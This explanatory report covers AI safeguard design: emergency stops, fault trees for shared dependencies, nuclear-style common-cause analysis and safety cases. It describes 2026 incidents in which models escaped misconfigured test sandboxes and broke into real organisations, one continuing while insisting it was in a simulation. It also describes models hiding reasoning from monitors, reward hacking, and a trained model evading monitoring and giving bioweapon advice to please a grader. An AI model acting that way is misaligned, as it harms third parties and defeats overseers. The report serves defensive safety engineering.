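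Permissions can limit misuse of the stop and restart controls. One person should be able to stop a model, because a mistaken stop wastes time and is easy to notice. Restarting it should require two people, because a mistaken restart could bring back the danger.

### What an emergency stop needs

Emergency staff need credentials that work when the company's login service is down, such as physical security keys that the machines can verify by themselves. They also need a network route that ordinary traffic cannot fill. Anyone who stole those credentials could cause serious damage, so each use should set off an alarm outside the system that the credentials control. Recovery instructions and phone numbers should also be available offline, because staff may be unable to open copies stored on the failed network.

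The machines running the model should enforce the stop locally. If an engine runs until it receives an order to stop, a cut cable can block that order and leave a dangerous model running. The engine should instead need a fresh signed permission at short intervals, such as every 30 seconds, and stop the model if none arrives. This rule should run in a small program that ordinary releases cannot change. Otherwise, the update that breaks the classifier might also break the stop.

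Drills should reproduce the failure that would make a stop necessary. Stopping a test job while every other system is working shows only that the stop works under normal conditions. A harder drill would block the control plane, the login service and the staff chat system, then ask the engineer on duty to stop a model. It should also cover rarely used targets, since Cloudflare's switch failed on a type of rule it had never disabled before. The drill should include the restart, which delayed some of OpenAI's clusters in 2024.

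The developer should measure the time from the first sign of trouble until the last machine stops generating tokens. An average can hide the most dangerous result. If 999 servers stop within five seconds and one never stops, the typical time is five seconds or less even though the model is still running.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that an emergency stop is reliable. After 12 monthly drills without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. If a program started a harmless job every day and stopped it through the real system, a year without a failure would lower that upper limit to about 0.8%. Daily tests would cover only ordinary conditions, so staff would still need to run the harder drills by hand.

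## Test and training environments protected by one setting

An emergency stop matters most when few other safeguards are running, and developers sometimes run a model that way on purpose. To learn whether a model could attack a hospital's network, a developer has to see its best attempt. If a classifier blocked the attempt, the model would look less capable than it is, and the developer might release it with too little protection. So developers switch off the classifiers for such tests and disconnect the test machines from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that testing without classifiers is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

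A model in training may have even less protection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so they may not refuse reliably. Network isolation can then be the only safeguard left, and it may depend on a single firewall rule or list of permitted addresses.

### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

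On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. On 30 July, it reported that models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs.

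The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, built the environment. According to the prompts, everything was a simulation and the models had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines in the exercises were connected to the internet without either company knowing.

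The first review missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found more runs with internet access and a fourth incident, from January, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | Runs | What happened to real systems | Response to signs that they were real |
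|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Harmful software it published ran on 15 systems, and it entered a security company's database | Maintained that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | It broke into a company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
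| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth; the model had been unable to abort its task |

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so even a slow monitor could have stopped it before it finished. But Anthropic generally ran automated reviews only afterwards, on a sample of transcripts. With six such runs among 141,006, a random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them.

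A much simpler check, a synthetic probe of the network, would have found the open connection before the tests began. A program on each machine could have tried to load an outside web page, which should fail if the machine is isolated. The probe has to run on every machine in the exercise because a model can move from the one it starts on to the others.

### From one layer to several

Anthropic admits that these tests depended mostly on one safeguard, the environment's settings. The models also had their safety training, but the prompt weakened that safeguard by describing the network as sealed and setting no limits on where to look for the hidden text. A model that reached a real company therefore had some reason to treat it as part of the exercise.

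Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. Before restarting the internal ones, it added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. A search of recent internal tests found various other misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

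Anthropic has asked outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to run a monitor that can end the exercise. Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target often looks for another way, as happened in at least two of the incidents.

Under the new rules, testers should also write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, whereas the statement becomes false and may mislead the model.

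Some of the new monitors can also be misled. When Anthropic tested them on the old transcripts, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But offline monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. A check on network traffic is a better second layer of protection because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

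Other companies have had the same problem. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that one of Meta's models hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company's misconfiguration gave the model internet access.

### OpenAI's autumn pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes network controls designed so that one compromised workload or supporting service cannot open access to the internet by itself. OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest, but now requires it whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

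On 20 September, a research model reached the internet during the run that OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed to stop. The model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), but a gap in the filtering of DNS lookups let it reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, the structured argument that the system was safe enough to run, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did detect the access.

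OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after a disclosure on 25 September, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

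OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It argues that alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure are not yet good enough to allow it. A complete ban is also easier to enforce than a list of exceptions, because any connection is a fault and an alarm can trigger without checking whether the run had permission.

The ban still relies on isolation, and OpenAI concedes that even several layers of isolation cannot guarantee that a more capable model will stay contained. OpenAI therefore has its strongest models continually attack the barriers. These models have found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate.

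### Damage to safeguards during training

Monitors read models' written reasoning for signs of cheating or sabotage, which works only if the reasoning is candid. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the reward calculation in reinforcement learning. Suppose a grader can read the reasoning and deducts points when a model writes that it will fake a test result and then does so. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing it down. If the grader cannot detect the cheating any other way, training rewards both behaviors.

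By spring 2026 Anthropic had found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on models' reasoning. It traced this to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments. The effect on the models is hard to measure, because a model that had learned to hide its reasoning well would look much like one that hides nothing. If a model did learn this, every monitor that reads its reasoning would be less reliable in every product that uses the model. Correcting the misconfigurations would help only models trained afterwards.

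Developers can undo bad training if they notice it early. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive disclaimers, which earned a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic resumed from a saved copy without these habits and changed the training environments that had produced them.

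Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a different fault that lasted much longer. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data had the wrong settings for several model generations. A broken filter like this causes no error, because training runs just as well on the extra data. A developer could test the filter by adding a few marked transcripts that it should remove, then searching for them in the finished dataset.

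#### The April freeze

During its month-long freeze on changes in April, Anthropic also rebuilt the software around its training environments. Rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification, and technical limits reduce the risk of accidentally training on reasoning. Anthropic found problems in over 10% of the environments, including rewards a model could win by cheating, broken tasks and misconfigurations. Every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could return to training.

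Anthropic later tested how much harm such flaws can do by training a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulated tasks, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model misbehaved less before this training.

So flawed training can weaken a model's refusals and make it more likely to attack the barriers and monitors around it. But the experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, so it is better evidence that this could happen than that it has happened to any released model.

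### The dispute over cause

Anthropic's explanation of its test incidents has changed. On 30 July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, because it was arguably reasonable for the models to think their targets were simulated. A month later it said that operational problems were not the whole cause. Its later alignment assessment concludes that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated. Anthropic regrets having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

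The best evidence for the change comes from reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Anthropic restarted the model at various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed single results from the run, without the history, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to judge the systems real.

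Opus 4.7's behaviour fits the operational explanation better. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue, so an accurate prompt might have stopped it. One misunderstanding plausibly disabled both the network isolation and Opus 4.7's own caution. Mythos 5's caution seems to have been too weak to rely on, even with a more accurate prompt. The research model may have stopped partly by luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

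In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, during which the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Because the access was intentional, these actions are hard to explain as a configuration failure.

The technology news site BTW Media argues that tests should restart only if network controls prevent a model from reaching an unauthorised system, whether or not the model can tell that the system is real. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

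Faults in training may partly explain the models' conduct. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. It also reports that Redwood Research, an outside group OpenAI brought in, saw agents pursuing a score rather than a longer-term scheme. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to its incidents, but it found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common as training went on.

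In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If those rates held outside the simulation, the newer models' behaviour would prevent a little over 60% of the incidents Mythos 5 would cause. A sealed network would prevent all of them, but only if it were sealed every time. In 2026, misconfigurations opened the network in tests of Anthropic's and Meta's models and in OpenAI's own training. When the classifiers are off and the network is open, the model's behaviour is the last safeguard, and it is a very weak one if the model does serious harm 30% of the time.

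## Showing that safeguards do not share a hidden dependency

Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their test network was sealed, but trying to load a single web page would have shown that it wasn't. Checking whether two safeguards are independent is harder, because both can work well for years and then fail together when something they share breaks.

An operating record without joint failures is weak evidence that safeguards share no hidden dependency. If joint failures happen at random, a service that has gone five years without one could still, at the 95% confidence level, have a true rate as high as one every 20 months. After five years of releases, much of that record also comes from machines and settings that no longer exist.

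A claim that safeguards are independent is more useful if it names the causes of failure it rules out. For example, an engineer can test the claim that no single error in the flag service, the configuration store or the release process can stop both the output classifier and the log, but "the classifiers and the log are independent" is too vague to test. The engineer first analyzes the system on paper, then causes failures on purpose.

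### A small fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event down through its causes. Causes joined by an AND gate must all occur to produce the event above them, while any one of the causes joined by an OR gate is enough.

Take a model with trained refusals, an input classifier, an output classifier and logging. The classifiers and the logging program all ask a shared flag service whether a request is exempt. The unwanted event is that the model answers a harmful request and reviewers get no record of it. Four things have to happen together:

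- The model's trained refusals fail (R).
- The input classifier fails (I), or the flag service wrongly exempts the request (F).
- The output classifier fails (O), or the flag service wrongly exempts the request (F).
- Logging fails (L), or the flag service wrongly exempts the request (F).

Written out, this is R and (I or F) and (O or F) and (L or F), which simplifies to:

R and [F or (I and O and L)]

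A cut set is a group of failures that together cause the unwanted event. It is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. This tree has two minimal cut sets. One is the failure of the refusals and the flag service, and the other is the failure of the refusals, both classifiers and logging. Failures of the refusals, the flag service and the input classifier also form a cut set, but it isn't minimal, because the event would happen even if the input classifier worked.

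Without the refusals, the flag service is a cut set of one, meaning that its failure alone defeats the two classifiers and the log. The refusals are the layer an attacker can work on directly, and once someone finds wording that the model will not refuse, a wrong flag is the only other failure needed.

The table shows what happens if the developer moves layers off the shared flag service. It assumes that the model fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests, each classifier misses 5% of them, logging loses 1% of records, the flag service wrongly exempts 0.1% of requests, and these failures are otherwise independent.

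| Layers that read the flag service | Minimal cut set that includes it | Harmful requests answered | Answered with no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers and logging | Refusals, flag service | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Both classifiers | Refusals, logging, flag service | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 570,000 |
| Input classifier only | Refusals, output classifier, logging, flag service | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 790,000 |
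| None | None | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

Moving only the log off the flag service makes unrecorded harmful answers about 29 times rarer. This does not directly prevent harmful answers, but staff who can see them will probably correct the flag sooner, which lowers the 0.1%. Moving the output classifier as well cuts harmful answers by about a quarter.

The fault tree can show that the model's refusals do not depend on the flag service only if the tree is complete. Suppose the same service also decides which version of the model answers. A wrong flag could then send public traffic to an early version with little safety training. The flag service would be a cut set of one, meaning that its failure alone could disable all four layers. An engineer therefore has to trace each cause downwards, from the flag service to the database it reads, the accounts that can edit it and the release process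 that updates it, and look for anything that appears under more than one layer.

### A dependency the diagram would have to show

A dependency diagram can include only the dependencies that engineers know about. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), on 9 July 2025 the company released a faulty code change to a control plane cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but was also managing some production inference, the work of answering live requests. API requests to GPT-4.1 mini failed more often for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search had significantly more errors for about 35 minutes, before OpenAI reversed the change.

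A diagram based on each control plane's intended purpose would probably have shown no link between the low-priority cluster and the public service. OpenAI reports a loss of service but no loss of safeguards. Offline monitoring could easily be treated as low-priority work, though, because nobody is waiting for its results. If a developer ran its monitoring on such a cluster, and the cluster also managed the machines that ran a live classifier, one bad release could stop both the classifier and the monitoring meant to find what the classifier missed.

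OpenAI added a safeguard to keep production inference off the low-priority cluster and strengthened its tests of major control plane changes. When it published its account, it was still moving existing production work to the right control plane and building a circuit breaker to prevent large unintended changes.

To catch this kind of link, a developer has to draw the diagram from the running system. A program could record daily which control plane manages each machine, which database each classifier reads and which accounts can change them, then compare the result with the fault tree. Any dependency that appears only in the live record is missing from the safety argument.

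### Testing the fault tree

#### Switching components off

In a fault test, engineers disable one component at a time and record which safeguards still work. They can do this on a group of machines that receives only synthetic probes, without exposing users to disabled safeguards. If logging stops when the flag service is disabled, but the dependency tree shows no link between them, the tree is missing a dependency.

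Engineers have to test what happens when a component returns wrong answers, as well as when it stops. If a flag service stops, it causes errors, and the classifiers may then fail closed. If it keeps running but returns "exempt" for every query, it fails the way Anthropic's flag did. Tests also have to run long enough for stored data to expire. In OpenAI's outage of December 2024, stored network addresses expired over about 20 minutes, so a five-minute test could have missed the dependence on the control plane.

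There are soon too many combinations to test. A system with 30 components needs 30 tests to disable each one alone, 435 to disable every pair and 4,060 to disable every group of three. The fault tree helps to choose among them, but tests chosen this way miss dependencies that the tree omits. Faults that nobody thought to inject also remain untested, as do those that appear only under the load of real traffic.

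Emergency controls should be among the components tested. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, and that the company said it would resume the paused work only after validating its fixes and completing more adversarial testing.

#### Comparing running settings with approved ones

Each server can report a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the settings it is using changes. A separate program compares this with the fingerprint of the approved settings. This catches unapproved edits, servers that missed an update and old values that a rollback left in memory. The server has to calculate the fingerprint from the settings in its memory, because the configuration store could hold the right threshold while the classifier uses an old one.

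The comparison cannot detect a bad setting that somebody approved. In a lapse like Anthropic's, the fingerprints could match on every server while outsiders went unchecked. The comparison also misses any server that nobody has set up to report. It could miss everything if the comparing program reads its approved values from the same store it is meant to check.

#### Checking every route

Developers can send test requests through every route to the model to check which safeguards actually run on each one, since this may differ from what the settings specify. Repeating the requests during the fault test, while a component is off, shows which safeguards still work on each route. For example, the output classifier may keep working without the flag service on the public chat page but fail on a partner's cloud platform, where engineers connected it differently.

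These probes do not test routes missing from the list or accounts that are treated differently from the test account. They also show only whether the layers worked at the time of the test. Two classifiers can pass on all six of a developer's routes while both read from the same fragile database, so probes cannot replace the diagram.

### How US nuclear regulators handle shared software faults

In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs systematically for common-mode failures. Federal design criteria now require a reactor's protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, to use techniques such as diverse components "to the extent practical".

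Digital equipment made the problem harder. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), staff guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that digital systems, except relatively simple ones, have too many potential failure mechanisms to test fully. Systems are vulnerable if their backups have identical designs, run copies of the same software, or interact in ways nobody has identified, especially through shared resources such as networks and power supplies.

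The Commission approved its current policy in May 2023. An applicant who wants to install a digital system must first assess whether the plant as a whole has enough layers of protection, and enough variety among them, to cope with a shared digital fault. The applicant then assumes each fault has happened and analyses its effects. The usual method is to go through every accident in the plant's safety analysis and check which protections remain.

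For each fault, the applicant must show that the design reasonably prevents it or limits its effects, or that the fault would add little risk. If the applicant can't show this for a significant fault, the plant must have another way to protect the reactor (a "diverse means"), and the applicant must document why the same cause is unlikely to disable it. The control room must also have displays and controls, independent of the digital system, that let operators start critical safety functions by hand, unless the applicant proposes an equally safe alternative.

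The policy suits faults whose probability is unknown. NRC guidance states that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, but analysts can still work out their consequences. The guidance also warns against relying on a particular published method for scoring a system's diversity, because nobody has benchmarked it.

The guidance is not binding, but an applicant that takes another approach has to explain how it meets the regulations. In November 2026 the NRC asked for comments on draft revisions to its guidance, meant to make digital upgrades of reactor protection systems easier. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the draft removes wording that seemed to stop plants from making such upgrades under a procedure that allows some changes without the NRC's prior approval. It also clarifies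 that the assessment it describes is meant to address common-cause software failure. gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) describes a wider proposal from September that would eliminate outdated reactor requirements and rely more on risk assessment.

An AI developer could use the same method without the paperwork. It would assume that its flag service had failed and write down what would still stop each serious harm. If the only safeguard listed for biological weapons was the model's trained refusals, the developer would know to add a diverse safeguard there.

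The NRC's rule on interconnected systems is also worth copying. Reviewers assess such systems by the methods appropriate for the most safety-significant part. A feature-flag service that can exempt traffic from a weapons classifier would then get the same scrutiny as the classifier, even if engineers built the service to test minor interface changes.

The comparison has limits because a reactor's critical safety functions are few and well understood, and its protection software changes slowly. An AI developer may change its settings several times a day, so an analysis could quickly become outdated. After every change, the developer would need to rerun the parts of the analysis that a program can check, and reserve the full analysis for new routes, new shared systems and new models.

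### What safety cases and laws require after a change

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the context in which a developer deploys the system. A case that relies on several layers of safeguards also depends on those layers not failing together, so a change to a shared setting can undermine the case even if the model stays the same.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

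The journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's training safety guidelines in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring. A member of another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check that the case is valid.

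The guidelines address change more directly than many safety documents do. OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. An unanswered high-priority alert also pauses a run automatically. But the rules apply to training, not to the chatbots the public uses. According to 卜, they call for several layers of protection without requiring developers to show that the layers fail independently. The dissenting report would be a good place to show this, if its writer had the fault tree and the power to order tests.

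OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets two sets of legal requirements for deployed models. One is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. The other is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

Under the framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's most serious risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it promises to reassess the risks and update its report, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined the justification. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and serious incidents.

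A broken classifier could undermine the justification, so the duty would seem to apply once OpenAI knew about it. The framework is less useful for a failure nobody has noticed. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. A flag that turns off the classifiers does not change those capabilities. A lapse as long as Anthropic's eleven months would span at least one of these checks and could still go unnoticed.

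The framework's other commitments are also removed from the day-to-day operation of the live system. OpenAI will assess the framework at least once a year and publish any material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. It also plans to investigate safety incidents and report them where the law requires.

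The framework does not list a change to a safeguard's settings as a trigger for a new assessment, and it does not require evidence that safeguards have no shared dependency. Developers could fill both gaps without a new law. They could state that the justification fails if any single component can disable both the classifiers and the log, and use the daily comparison of the fault tree with the running system to report when that becomes true.

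### Whether redundancy makes a system safer

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons accidents, and others argue that redundancy can make a system more dangerous. Extra safeguards add complexity, can introduce new shared faults, and can make people overconfident.

Several failures described earlier support this view. OpenAI's December 2024 outage began with a program meant to make its services more reliable. Ariane 5's backup guidance unit did not protect against the error that stopped the main one. The NRC guidance likewise warns that digital upgrades can create new ways to fail by connecting functions that used to run on separate equipment. It also requires attention to shared defects that make protective equipment act when nothing is wrong. In an AI service, such a defect could cause two classifiers to start blocking ordinary homework.

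A second copy of a component can increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Suppose a developer installs two flag services, each of which wrongly exempts 0.1% of requests. If either service can grant an exemption, the error rate rises to about 0.2%. If both must agree, and their errors are independent, it falls to one in a million. But a program has to compare the two answers, and if that program wrongly exempts 0.05% of requests, the overall error rate is still about half what it was with one service.

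Overconfidence is harder to measure. A reviewer who knows that two classifiers have passed an answer may read it less carefully, and a manager may approve a riskier release because the chart shows five layers of safeguards. A fault tree could add to this overconfidence, since a neat diagram with small probabilities looks more certain than the guesses behind it.

These are good arguments against adding copies by habit, but they apply less to a backup that is simple and works differently. The NRC's policy accepts a backup that performs a different function from the system it backs up. The backup can use equipment below full safety grade if the quality is sufficient, and an operator can start it by hand if there is enough time. An AI developer's equivalent might be the daily comparison of the engines' request counts with the classifiers' results, which has few parts, needs no flag service and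 does not involve judging whether an answer is harmful.

Nuclear regulators have also accepted that a separate backup is not always necessary. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), the NRC's staff asked the Commission to let applicants use risk assessments to show that they had enough protection, even without a diverse automatic backup. The Commission agreed, with edits. A developer could similarly leave its profanity filter on shared machines and spend the savings on its weapons classifier.

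Separate infrastructure is easiest to justify when the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and when a shared fault accounts for much of the remaining risk. In the fault tree above, moving the log easily meets the second condition. Once the log and the output classifier have been moved, moving the input classifier too would change the figures by only 1% or 2%.

How hard it is to separate the layers depends on what they currently share. Anthropic's linear probe needs little extra compute because it reuses the main model's activations, so moving it to a separate engine would lose much of that saving. It would be more practical to keep the shared probe and put an independent classifier behind it, or run that classifier on a sample of traffic.

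The separate part also needs an owner who updates it and tests it with the main system off. If the same team releases both parts from the same preset, one release can break both, even though they run on separate machines. A small team that can't maintain a second system properly would probably be safer with one well-tested classifier that fails closed and a log that the classifier's flags can't switch off.
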